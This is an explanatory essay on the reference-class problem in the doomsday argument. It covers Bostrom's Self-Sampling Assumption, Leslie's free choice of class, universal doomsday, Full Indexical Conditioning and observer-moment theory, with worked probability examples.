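# The reference-class problem in the doomsday argument

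## What is the doomsday argument, and how does it depend on a reference class?

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many people will ever live. Most of the literature uses an estimate that roughly 60 billion people had lived by the start of this century. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, a person alive today has a fairly ordinary place in the order of births. If humanity instead spreads through the galaxy and trillions more people live, the same person belongs to a tiny early minority. Supporters conclude that anyone who takes this into account should consider a small total more likely than they did before. To reach that conclusion, a person has to treat herself as a random sample from some group, called the reference class. Philosophers disagree about who belongs to this class, and the forecast changes with the answer.

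### From urns to people

In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996) introduces the reasoning with two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million. The balls in each urn are numbered consecutively from 1, and the player does not know which urn is which. She draws a ball at random from the left urn and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. If she began with even odds, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) now gives a 99.999% probability that the left urn is the small one. The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people and the urns with possible human histories. A person's number is her birth rank, her position in the order of all human births.

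The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, in the early 1980s, but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard of Carter's idea at second hand, published it in 1989 and defended it at length in his book *The End of the World* (1996). The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published a similar argument in 1989, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at his own in 1993. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) reports that Gott used only the 200,000 years humanity had lasted to infer a 95% probability that it had between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores everything else people know about the risks they face. Leslie's version starts with an estimate of those risks and then adjusts it.

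One objection is that any particular birth rank is improbable, so nothing follows from having one. Bostrom answers that a rank counts as evidence only because it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, not because it is improbable. Another objection is that people have always known roughly when they live, and so learn nothing new. Bostrom answers this with a thought experiment borrowed from Leslie. A person in an isolation chamber does not know her birth rank and gives even odds to two hypotheses, that few people will ever live and that many will. If she found that her rank was higher than the smaller total, she would know that many people will live. Finding that it was not higher must therefore favour the smaller total at least a little, since it would be incoherent to let the evidence change her odds in one direction only. On this view, someone who has always known her rank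 but has not drawn this conclusion should now make the same correction.

### The calculation

The argument needs a premise to replace the urn draw, since nobody actually draws people from an urn. Bostrom's premise is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which each person should reason as if she had been randomly selected from all the observers in her reference class. An observer is any being that can belong to such a class. The SSA is a rule for setting certain conditional probabilities and does not imply that any such selection took place. Its wording does not specify which reference class to use.

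Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, works through a simplified case with only two possible totals, 200 billion humans or 200 trillion. Suppose that the ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5% and the larger one 95%. If the reference class is all humans, the chance of having any given birth rank is one divided by the total. A rank of about 60 billion is possible on both hypotheses, so the posterior probability of the smaller total is

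(0.05 / 200 billion) ÷ (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98.

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 5% to about 98%. This rise is the doomsday shift. It occurs with any prior that gives both hypotheses some probability, but the final probability depends on the prior. In this example, the birth rank multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000. Someone who started with a prior of 0.1% would end at about 50%, and someone who started even lower could still expect a long future for humanity. The argument also concerns a number of births, not a date, and a small population could take a very long time to reach 200 billion.

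Bostrom does not regard the premise as proved. By 2002 he thought the isolation chamber left a gap in the argument, because it was unclear whether anyone could describe a state in which a person has all of today's evidence about the risks to humanity but no idea of her birth rank. Without such a state, a sceptic need not accept the probabilities that the calculation needs.

### Where the reference class enters

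The factor of 1,000 comes entirely from the likelihood 1/N, where N is the size of the reference class. Changing the class changes N and may also change how N differs between the two hypotheses.

In many problems the choice of reference class makes no difference. Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002) describes one hundred prison cells, ninety blue and ten red, with one prisoner in each. Suppose polar bears occupy ten of the blue cells. A human prisoner who cannot see the colour of his cell should put the chance that it is blue at 80 in 90, whether or not his reference class includes polar bears, because he knows he is not one. The choice matters when the number of members in the class depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates a man in Room 1 however it lands. If the coin lands heads, the machine also creates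 a second man in Room 2. When the man in Room 1 learns which room he is in, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of one third for heads. If the machine would have put a rock in Room 2 instead of a second man, the probability is one half, because nobody could have found himself to be a rock.

Olum gives a less obvious example. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in the remaining rooms if it lands tails. A human in one of the first ten rooms wonders how the coin landed. The probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees are in her reference class and 50% if they are not. Olum finds it absurd that she should have to investigate the intellect of chimpanzees when she already knows she is not one, and he counts this as a reason to reject this way of reasoning altogether. A defender of the SSA has to accept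 that the probability depends on whether chimpanzees are in the reference class. The question of humanity's future has the same structure as the coin toss, since the hypotheses differ in how many later beings there will be.

### Outsiders

The argument weakens if the class also includes many observers who exist regardless of how long humanity lasts, such as members of alien species. Suppose there are R of these outsiders. Only one of the R + N observers has a given human birth rank, so the likelihood becomes 1/(R + N). When R is large compared with both human totals, the two likelihoods are nearly equal, and the birth rank provides little evidence for either total. The figures below use the same totals and priors as before.

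| Outsiders in the class (R) | Posterior probability of 200 billion humans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 2 trillion | 83% |
| 200 trillion | 9.5% |
| 2,000 trillion | 5.5% |

In the last row the doomsday shift has almost gone, although nothing about humanity or its dangers has changed.

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom explains the cancellation with a universe known to contain a million small civilizations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. A randomly chosen observer is 1,000 times more likely to be human if humanity is one of the large civilizations. But if she is human, she is 1,000 times less likely to be among the first 200 billion humans in a large civilization than in a small one. The two factors cancel, so her prior about humanity's size doesn't change. Bostrom concludes that anyone who applies the SSA must include every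 outsider in the count, a requirement that Leslie rejects.

Olum objects that humanity's prospects should not depend on creatures in regions of space that can never affect the Earth. Bostrom replies that the physical risks do not depend on these creatures. Only a person's degree of belief about the risks does, and beliefs about distant places and nearby ones often bear on each other. This answers the charge of mysterious influence, but the forecast still depends on how many other observers there are, which nobody knows.

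Including aliens in the reference class fully cancels the doomsday argument only if one knows what proportion of civilizations are small. If the proportion is unknown, an early birth rank is evidence about it. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, call the result "universal doomsday". They start from the theory of cosmic inflation, on which the universe contains infinitely many civilizations. If an appreciable fraction of these lasted long enough to colonise their galaxies, nearly all observers would live late in such civilizations. Since people on Earth do not, long-lived civilizations are probably rare, and humanity, as one civilization among the rest, will probably not become one.

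If all civilizations tend to survive or die out together, the number of outsiders, R, is no longer fixed. It rises and falls with N, so R + N can again differ by a factor of 1,000 between the hypotheses. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin therefore confine the argument to dangers that civilizations have in common. The orbit of one particular asteroid threatens only the Earth, and the argument gives no reason to think a collision with it more likely. But the process that forms asteroid belts operates around many stars. If that process produces more asteroids than astronomers have detected, civilizations everywhere are at greater risk, and the argument does make that possibility more probable.

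How much of the original shift returns depends on how closely the fates of civilizations are correlated. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, let f be the unknown fraction of civilizations that become large. If a large civilization has k times as many members as a small one, the probability that a random observer finds herself as early as people on Earth do is 1/(1 + f(k − 1)). If k is one million and every value of f is equally likely beforehand, humanity's chance of a long future falls from 50% to about 7%, whereas the ordinary doomsday argument would lower it to about one in a million. If all civilizations share a single fate, f can only be 0 or 1, and the full shift returns.

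The milder figure, however, depends on what one assumes about the number of threats. Gerig and colleagues also compare two models in which that number is uncertain and the prior chance of survival is nearly the same. The posterior chance is about 2% where belief in a large number of threats falls off steeply, and about four in a million where it falls off slowly and k is a billion. All these results also rest on the assumption that the Self-Indication Assumption is false. That principle treats a person's existence as evidence for a universe with more observers, and it would cancel both the universal argument and the ordinary one.

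Descriptions of the universal argument differ. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, but holds that one should use birth rank to update one's confidence in theories about how common short-lived civilizations are, rather than apply Bayes' theorem to the frequency itself. *How to Select Observers* (2020) treats the ordinary and universal arguments as two expressions of the same effect, if the effect exists.

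### Five candidates from 1996

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of reference class does not alter any substantive conclusion, provided the class is large enough for the question. Their example is a woman born in Wales who knows nothing about the populations of countries. If her reference class is the people of Wales and the United States, her birth is evidence that the Welsh make up a large share of it. If she widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, the Welsh share is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of the British, and her birth is evidence that both of these are large.

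This is correct for proportions, but a forecast of N also depends on how the proportions vary with N. When R is fixed, a larger human total means a larger human share of all observers, so the wide class gives 5.5% while the class of humans alone gives 98%. Brewer and colleagues would presumably say that the class of humans alone is too small for the question, but someone still has to decide what a large enough class contains.

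Bostrom had listed five possible answers in 1996, and thought that nobody had yet given convincing grounds for choosing between them. The class might consist of all individuals who

- actually think about the doomsday argument at some time;
- could understand it if somebody explained it to them;
- have some idea of their own approximate place in human history;
- are self-aware; or
- are conscious.

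Leslie answers that a person may largely choose the class to suit the question she is asking. Bostrom wanted a criterion, and he saw that each of the five is a matter of degree. Some people think about the argument more clearly than others, and it is uncertain whether a muddled thinker should count as much as a clear one. He suggested counting episodes of thought or experience instead of whole individuals, an idea he later developed into a theory of observer-moments, but borderline cases remain.

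The choice of reference class also changes the calculation. If every conscious being counts, the class may include many animals, and perhaps one day digital minds. A person's rank is then nowhere near 60 billion, and nobody knows what it is. If only people who think about the doomsday argument count, the rank is far lower, and the forecast is about how many people will ever think about the argument rather than how many will ever live. Suppose the two hypotheses are that one million people will ever think about it and that one billion will, with priors of 5% and 95% as before. A person early enough to fit both should again put about 98% on the smaller number. But a total of one million does not require a catastrophe. Philosophers might settle the matter, or the public might lose interest, and humanity could then go on for millions of years with hardly anyone thinking about the argument.

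Bostrom notes that none of the other four classes allows this harmless conclusion. People who had stopped thinking about the argument would still be conscious and self-aware, know roughly when they lived, and be able to understand it.

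## Can the reference class be chosen to suit the question, as Leslie says?

In *The End of the World*, Leslie suggests that little may depend on the choice of reference class. He also suggests that a person may pick whatever class fits her question, and that even an oddly narrow class does no harm if she adjusts her prior probabilities. Bostrom agrees that a person may choose her question, but denies that this lets her choose her reference class.

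### Leslie's answer

*The Doomsday Argument* quotes Leslie on the choice of reference class: "Perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". His reason is that the doomsday argument can warn people about the next few centuries, whatever humanity may later become. If no disaster happens, a great many people will be born in those centuries, and he expects few of them to be borderline cases, such as machines that people might call human.

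The next few centuries are probably not enough to support the warning Leslie had in mind. *The end is nigh* (Leslie 1996) reports that the doomsday argument raised his own estimate of the risk of extinction within 500 years from about 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 13. At roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year, five more centuries would add 65 billion people to the 60 billion already born. The argument would then only about double the odds of even immediate extinction relative to survival to the end of the period, raising 5% to about 10%. The rest of the increase must come from faster population growth or from people born later still, and Leslie's article does compare early extinction with the colonisation of the galaxy. If the calculation includes the far future, it again matters which of its inhabitants count. Bostrom worries more generally that the difficulty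 of defining the class may be a symptom of some deeper fault in the argument.

Leslie's proposal starts with a player who wants to know how many of the coloured balls in an urn are red. Red shades into pink and purple, so she has to decide where it ends, but no boundary is the correct one. She picks a range of shades, notes whether the ball she has drawn falls within it, and applies Bayes' theorem to the number of balls in that range. A different range would answer a different question. The philosopher Paul Franceschi (2009) explains in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* that, under Leslie's proposal, a player may treat a red ball either as a red ball or as a red-or-green ball, and the calculation works both ways. Leslie says that someone who asks about the future of humanity may likewise count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or leave them out if she cares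 only about people like those alive now.

Bostrom accepts that this solves part of the problem. Bayes' theorem leaves open which hypotheses to test, and a person may ask how many blue-eyed people will ever live. But the player with the urn already knows that she drew her ball at random from all the balls in it, and her choice of which colours to count doesn't change what it contains. In the doomsday argument, the population from which a person is a random sample is itself in dispute, and Bostrom regards identifying it as the central problem in assessing the argument.

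Leslie does recognise that some classes look suspicious, and he discusses a man whose class is everybody born no earlier than he was. Suppose the man was born this week and births continue at a steady rate. His class will be about 5,200 times larger if humanity lasts another century (about 5,200 weeks) than if it ends this week. Treating himself as a random member of the class therefore multiplies the odds on extinction this week by about 5,200. Leslie replies, crediting Carter, that the prior probability of extinction in any particular week is tiny. A prior of one in a billion, for example, would rise to about one in 190,000, which is still too low to be alarming.

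### Classes that are too wide or too narrow

Bostrom thinks some classes are impermissible whatever the priors. He gives the class of all oak trees and humans as an example of one that is too wide. Suppose two hypotheses agree on how many humans will ever live but differ greatly on how many oaks there will be. If a person could regard herself as a random sample from all oaks and humans, finding that she came early in the series would be evidence that there will be few oaks. Bostrom objects that she could not have turned out to be an oak, so her place in the series is no evidence of how many oaks there will be.

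A class is too narrow if a person defines it by her own position, for example as everybody born on or after the day she was born. She is bound to be among its earliest members, however long humanity lasts. Bostrom explains the mistake with a washing machine that will stop at some moment in the next hour, with every moment equally likely. Its owner checks after 15 minutes, finds it running, and wonders whether it will still be running half an hour later. The check rules out the first 15 minutes. Of the remaining 45 minutes, the last 15 come after the time she is asking about, so the probability that it will still be running then is one third.

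Now suppose that a hidden timer has fixed the stopping time in advance. A computer reads the timer, picks a random moment between the start and the stop, and tells the owner to inspect the machine at that moment. She is certain to find it running, so finding it running is no evidence of when it will stop, but the time of the inspection is. An inspection after 2 minutes and 5 seconds is more probable if the machine is set for a short run. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 52% that it will stop within the next ten minutes, compared with 17% if she had just happened to look at that time.

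The owner would go wrong if she treated the inspection as a random moment from only the part of the run after the first two minutes. The inspection came five seconds into that part, which would seem remarkably early unless the machine were about to stop, so she would put the chance of its stopping within the next 30 seconds at about 30%. The correct figure is about 6%, because the computer picked a moment from the whole run. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that a person should not define the reference class, openly or covertly, by reference to herself.

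The shorter interval leaves out the chance that the inspection falls within it. If the machine runs for T minutes, a random moment has a probability of (T − 2)/T of falling after the first two. Given that it does, its probability density is 1/(T − 2). The product is 1/T, the same as for the whole run. The owner could therefore use the shorter interval if she first allowed for that chance, but she needs the whole run to calculate it. Likewise, a person could start from the class of people born this week or later and correct for her presence in it, provided she already knew the wider class from which she was a random sample. Leslie's appeal to a low prior does not make this correction, because it relies on the ordinary evidence that humanity will not end this week, and that evidence is not about how the person came to be in the class.

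### Why the priors cannot repair the choice

Bostrom argues that the choice of reference class changes the strength of the doomsday shift but not the ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids. A single prior could therefore compensate for at most one choice of class.

Bostrom's example in *The Doomsday Argument* uses the class of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose someone is convinced that this group will die out when humanity does, and on ordinary evidence gives a 25% probability to that happening before 2100. Bostrom supplies only this prior, so the other numbers here are illustrative. If survival beyond 2100 would mean ten times as many humans in total, using the class of all humans raises the probability of extinction before 2100 from 25% to 77%. Nobody knew about the discovery before 1953, so the number of people who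 ever know about it may depend much more on how long humanity survives. If survival beyond 2100 would make that number a hundred times larger, using the class of people who know about the discovery raises the probability from 25% to 97%.

Both results concern the same event and start from the same prior. To get 77% from the narrower class, the person would have to use a prior of 3.2%, although her evidence supports 25%. Bostrom accepts that one can always find a number that gives the desired answer, but that number is no longer anyone's prior probability.

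A low prior can still prevent an absurd forecast, and Bostrom has used one this way himself. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver had objected that the doomsday argument also applies to a single life. They said that someone who counts the minutes since he first realised this should expect to die before he finishes reading their article. Bostrom replies in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* that the prior probability of dying within half an hour is so small that it would stay small even after a considerable shift. He then says that this reply concedes too much, because it accepts a reference class made up only of beings who are aware of the doomsday argument and ignores the minutes of other people's lives, which would count as outsiders. He thinks there should be no shift at all in this case.

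Leslie's proposal looks more attractive when the class is a natural one. A woman with haemophilia, an inherited disorder of blood clotting, might estimate how many haemophiliacs there will ever be by counting those born before her and treating herself as a random member of the group. Bostrom thinks this seems reasonable only because people tacitly assume that haemophiliacs will remain a roughly constant share of humanity. Suppose instead that a genetic therapy may eliminate the disorder long before humanity dies out. If she gives the therapy an even chance, and it would cut the total number of haemophiliacs to a tenth, then treating herself as a random haemophiliac raises the therapy's probability from 50% to 91%. Merely having the disease would give her special grounds for expecting a medical advance.

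If her class is all humans, and as many people will live with the therapy as without it, the probability stays at 50%. This answer is more sensible, and it comes from a class wider than the group she asked about. Bostrom concludes that a person cannot use several reference classes for the same inference without contradicting herself. He admits that many classes still fall within his limits.

### Defences of using several classes

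In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Fergus Simpson (2016) thinks having several classes is harmless, and compares birth rank with latitude. In his comparison, everybody is ranked by birthplace, starting at the South Pole, and each person knows only about the places south of their own. Simpson was born at about 56°N. He can think of himself as one of the world's people, a European, a Briton, a Scot, or somebody born in a particular hospital. In each class, the number of people born south of him is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him. The estimates differ because each is for a different total.

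Simpson adds that people should not choose a landmark after the fact, because they can see the landmarks they have recently passed but not the ones they have just missed, which for him might include the arrival of strong AI. If he picked a landmark not far to the south, such as the Mediterranean, he would find relatively few people between it and himself, but he should not conclude that few people live to the north. Similarly, relatively few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but that is no reason to expect an imminent catastrophe.

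This restriction rules out Leslie's class of people born as late as oneself or later, so Simpson defends the use of several classes without defending all of Leslie's. It probably also rules out the class of people who know about Crick and Watson, since that class begins with a recent event. But haemophilia is not a recent landmark, so the restriction does not seem to stop the haemophiliac from predicting a cure. The latitude example does not show this difficulty because it does not specify how the totals are related. Two estimates of different totals can still conflict when a person has other beliefs that connect the totals.

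It can also be hard to tell whether a landmark is fair. Leslie foresaw the complaint that a class beginning when humans split from the Neanderthals is too much like a class beginning with oneself. The economist Robin Hanson took up this complaint on a mailing list in 1998, while objecting to a class that included humanity's non-biological successors. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, answered that Leslie had been discussing whether to leave out early people, not whether to let in later beings. Hanson (1998), replying under the same title, said he objected to combining a strict boundary in the past with a generous one in the future. This combination makes people alive today seem earlier than they would in an unbiased class, and so makes a small total seem more probable. On Hanson's view, one cannot judge where a class should end without considering where it begins.

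The cosmologists Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin (2008), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, recommend that people consider themselves typical of any class they belong to, and narrow the class if they have evidence that they are untypical of it. The haemophiliac belongs both to the class of haemophiliacs and to the class of humans. If she has no evidence that she is untypical of either, she cannot use the recommendation to decide which forecast to accept.

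Franceschi also uses more than one class, but he reasons differently about each. He starts with an urn that holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls, depending on a coin toss. If all the balls are in the urn before the draw, drawing number 5 gives a 99% probability that there are only 10. If the urn always holds 10 balls at the draw, and somebody may add 990 afterwards, drawing number 5 is no evidence about the final total. Franceschi sees no objective way to decide which urn humanity resembles, so he gives each a probability of one half.

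He then lets red balls stand for present-day humans and green balls for a more advanced subspecies that may succeed them. If the doomsday shift applies to the red balls but green balls arrive later, the end of present-day humans would not be the end of the human species. Franceschi gives the arrival of the green balls a probability of one half as well, which produces four equally probable cases. Only the case in which the shift applies to present-day humans and nobody succeeds them is frightening, so he puts the probability of a frightening doomsday at no more than one quarter.

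Franceschi is right that the end of a narrow class need not be the end of a wider one. The figure of one quarter is much less secure, because it comes from dividing the possibilities into four and treating them as equally likely. If there were two possible successor subspecies, and each had an even chance of appearing, the same method would give one eighth. The forecast would depend on how finely we classify humanity's descendants, which is close to the problem Franceschi set out to solve.

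### Full Indexical Conditioning

Brewer and colleagues claim that any large enough reference class will do. They base this claim on a method they call Full Indexical Conditioning, which defines a reasoner, Alice, by everything she knows and remembers. They then calculate the probability, under each hypothesis, that somebody with exactly these memories exists and is also the one selected from the reference class.

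Alice is the woman born in Wales in their example, and she wants to compare its population with that of the United States. Every Welsh person has the same minute probability, ε, of matching her description. The probability that she exists is therefore ε times the population of Wales, and the probability that she is selected, if she exists, is one divided by the combined population of the two countries. Multiplying these gives

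ε × (Welsh population) ÷ (Welsh population + US population).

Apart from the constant ε, this is the Welsh share of the total. If Alice knew nothing else and considered every possible share equally likely, her birth would raise the probability that Wales is the larger country from one half to three quarters. Widening the class changes the denominator, but the result is still a share, or a product of shares. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the reference-class problem appears only when people write the unknowns as population sizes instead of proportions.

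They then apply the method to the doomsday argument. Alice's description now includes her birth rank, which only one person can have. The probability that she exists is ε for any total number of humans, N, that is at least her rank. The probability of selecting her is 1/N, so the method reproduces the ordinary doomsday shift. To test a wider class, they compare *Homo sapiens*, which has S members in total, with the genus *Homo*, which has H. If f is the fraction of the genus that belongs to *Homo sapiens*, then S = fH. The likelihood is proportional to 1/(fH) if Alice is selected from the species and to 1/H if she is selected from the genus.

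The two likelihoods differ by a factor of 1/f. Brewer and colleagues say this factor is an irrelevant constant for estimating H but matters to anyone interested in S or f. It is constant only if beliefs about f are independent of beliefs about H, which they acknowledge is unusual in problems of this kind.

The haemophiliac's question has the same structure, with haemophiliacs in place of the species and all humans in place of the genus. If H is the same with or without the therapy, the wide class gives both hypotheses the same likelihood, while the narrow class favours the therapy by a factor of ten. Yet the class of haemophiliacs seems large enough for her question, which is how many haemophiliacs there will be. Brewer and colleagues could reply that she is really asking what share of humanity will have the disease, which calls for a class of all humans. That reply gives the sensible answer,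 but then the wording of her question does not settle the class. She also has to consider which larger population her group belongs to and how the two might vary together.

Brewer and colleagues side with Bostrom against Leslie on classes that are too narrow. They say that a class smaller than the group the question is about gives incorrect results. If Alice wants to know what proportion of the British are Welsh but includes only herself in the class, the denominator disappears, and the method becomes a rival one, Radford Neal's, which they reject. The people who know about Crick and Watson are likewise too small a class for a question about the survival of humanity. This verdict does not involve adjusting the priors.

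Brewer and colleagues' condition sets no upper limit on how broad a reference class can be. They hold that the class need have nothing to do with consciousness, since someone could use data about one rock to learn about rocks in general. On that view, a person who asks what share of all oaks and humans are human should include the oaks, and the fact that she is human becomes evidence that oaks are comparatively rare. Bostrom devised his example to rule out such inferences. Brewer and colleagues could answer that an oak cannot reason about its own circumstances, but that would be a criterion for membership, which is what Bostrom had asked for. They leave a formal theory of reference classes to a later paper.

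## How does Bostrom's switch to observer-moments change the argument?

Bostrom rejects Leslie's free choice of reference class but does not replace it with a single correct class. Instead, he makes the class consist of observer-moments, which are brief stretches of experience, rather than people. He also lets the same person use different classes at different times. Switching to observer-moments doesn't by itself remove the argument's shift in probability toward early extinction, but letting the class vary can.

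### From observers to observer-moments

Bostrom sets out the theory in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), a person should reason as if her present observer-moment were randomly sampled from all observer-moments in its reference class.

Bostrom's first example is a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and never remembers how long he has been in either room. Two thirds of his observer-moments are in Room 1, so he should always think there is a two-thirds chance that he is there. The original SSA doesn't help him, because he already knows which observer he is. The exact length of an observer-moment doesn't matter if all are equally long, though Bostrom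 suggests measuring length by the amount of experience rather than by clock time.

If every observer-moment belongs to one class, the doomsday argument still works and may become more alarming. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), a forum post, makes the crude assumption that about as much of human history lies ahead as behind. With 100 billion births so far and 150 million more each year, humanity would have about 700 years left. But many of those 100 billion people died in infancy, and people now live much longer, so a larger share of human experience than of births is recent. The post estimates that people had lived one to two trillion person-years by 2012. A population of seven billion would live through that much again in about 200 years.

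Counting a different unit could reverse the conclusion. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) considers counting intellectual communities. There were many in the past, but modern communications have left only one. If civilisation collapses and people survive, there will be many again, whereas a civilisation able to colonise the galaxy would probably remain a single community. Since the argument favours futures with fewer of the counted units, it would then make galactic colonisation more probable. Neal does not recommend this unit, but thinks that supporters of the doomsday argument have no evident reason to exclude it.

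### The incubator

Bostrom's main example, Incubator, version III, adds beards and an hour of darkness to an earlier version of the case. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate rooms. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded observer. Each observer knows the set-up and spends an hour in darkness, unable to see his beard, and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. If each hour counts as one observer-moment, there are four observer-moments after heads and two after tails.

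Once the lights are on, an observer with a white beard knows that the coin landed heads, because he exists only in that case. He is like the people of later centuries, who will exist only if humanity survives. The observer with a black beard exists either way, so he can't tell from his beard how the coin landed. He is like a person alive today, who exists whether or not humanity has a long future.

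Suppose that all these observer-moments belong to the same class. After heads, one observer-moment in four belongs to someone who knows he has a black beard; after tails, one in two does. An observer who knows he has a black beard should therefore make a small-scale version of the doomsday shift and put the probability of heads at 1/3, like the man in Room 1 in the earlier case.

Bostrom then divides the class according to each observer-moment's situation. Observer-moments in darkness form one class, those that know they have a black beard form another, and those that know they have a white beard form a third. The black-bearded observer-moment is the only one in its class whether the coin landed heads or tails, so its evidence has a probability of 1 in both cases. The probability of heads therefore no longer shifts from 1/2.

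This seems to break the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. While still in darkness, the observer can reason that his beard is certainly black if the coin landed tails, and has an even chance of being black if it landed heads. He should therefore already believe that if his beard is black, the probability of heads is 1/3. When the lights come on and he sees a black beard, he should adopt that figure.

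Bostrom replies that the observer has lost information as well as gained it. In darkness, the observer knew that his current observer-moment was ignorant of its beard colour, which is no longer true. The word "this" in "this observer-moment has a black beard" also now refers to a different observer-moment. Bayes' theorem therefore does not require him to carry the earlier figure over. Bostrom claims only that the observer may change classes, and that anyone content with the answer 1/3 can keep a single class throughout.

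The reply needs to restrict which changes of situation justify a new reference class. Anyone who learns something loses the knowledge that she is currently ignorant of it, and if that were always enough to release her from her earlier reasoning, she could ignore almost any evidence. Bostrom answers that a class contains the observer-moments that are "relevantly similar" to one's own, but he admits that it may be impossible to define relevance exactly.

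### The Observation Equation

Bostrom turns the theory into a formula, the Observation Equation. In the version that Bostrom (2005) gives in a conference paper, it is

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_α ∩ Ω(w_σ)|, summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e.

Here α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. The sum covers every possible observer-moment σ of which both h and e are true. The possible world that contains σ is w_σ, and P_α(w_σ) is its prior probability. Ω_α is α's reference class and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in that world, so the denominator is the number of members of the class in that world. The constant γ makes the probabilities of the rival hypotheses add up to one.

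In words, one divides the prior probability of each possible world equally among the observer-moments in it that belong to the reference class. One then keeps only the shares of observer-moments that have the evidence, and finds the fraction of that total that comes from worlds where the hypothesis is true.

In Incubator with a single class, the black-bearded observer-moment's share is 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 after heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 after tails, so the probability of heads is 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3. With the relative class, the share is 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 after either result, so the probability of heads is 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. The equation works with either class, so it can't be used to choose between them.

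### Two limits on the class

The simplest way to avoid the doomsday shift would be to use the minimal reference class, which contains only observer-moments that cannot be told apart from one's own. Bostrom argues in *Observation Selection Theory* that this class is too narrow, using an example called Blackbeards and Whitebeards. There are three rooms with one observer in each, and two equally probable theories about the observers' beards. On the first theory, two observers have black beards and one has a white beard, while on the second the numbers are reversed. Each observer can see only his own beard.

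An observer who sees that his beard is black should favour the first theory, under which black beards are more common. If the reference class includes all the observers, his evidence has a probability of 2/3 under the first theory and 1/3 under the second, so the first theory's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the class is minimal, everybody in it has a black beard under both theories, so the probability stays at 1/2.

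| Reference class | Incubator: probability of heads, given a black beard | Blackbeards and Whitebeards: probability of the first theory, given a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Minimal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answer Bostrom wants to allow | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The same fault would make some theories in cosmology impossible to test. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, random processes such as radiation from black holes would produce some deluded observers who got this reading even if the true temperature were 3.1 kelvin. If a person's reference class contains only observer-moments with exactly her own evidence, all of them get a reading of 2.7 whatever the true temperature is, so she can't use the measurement to decide between the two temperatures. Bostrom concludes that the class has to include some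 observer-moments with different evidence.

The universal reference class, at the other extreme, contains every observer-moment. Bostrom's 2005 paper illustrates its effects with Adam and Eve, who know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants. Suppose that they put the chance of pregnancy at 50%, and that a pregnancy would lead to two billion people in all. They are certain to be among the first two humans if Eve does not conceive, since there will be no others, but the chance of being that early is only one in a billion if she does. Bayes' theorem then lowers the probability of pregnancy from 50% to about one in a billion, although nothing about human biology has changed.

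Bostrom's relative class blocks the serpent's argument. People born later know that Eve conceived, so Adam and Eve can leave them out of the class and keep the ordinary medical estimate. However, Bostrom does not claim the universal class is incoherent. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of the book, he calls advice like the serpent's "deeply counterintuitive" but says anyone who can live with it may keep the universal class. According to *Observation Selection Theory*, Leslie is willing to.

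### The subjective element

Many reference classes lie between the minimal and the universal one, and Bostrom suspects that no argument will ever single out the right one. He compares choosing a class to choosing a prior. Reasonable people can start with different priors, and he sees no reason they should not also start with different classes.

Some inferences of this kind are still less doubtful than others. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom proposes that an inference is rigorous to the extent that it gives the same result with any class a reasonable person might use. The inference about background radiation does very well on this test. It needs a class only slightly wider than the minimal one, because most observers get readings close to the true temperature. He also considers why drivers so often seem to be in the slow lane. The explanation that slow lanes contain more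 observer-moments than fast ones works unless a driver's class somehow favours people in fast lanes.

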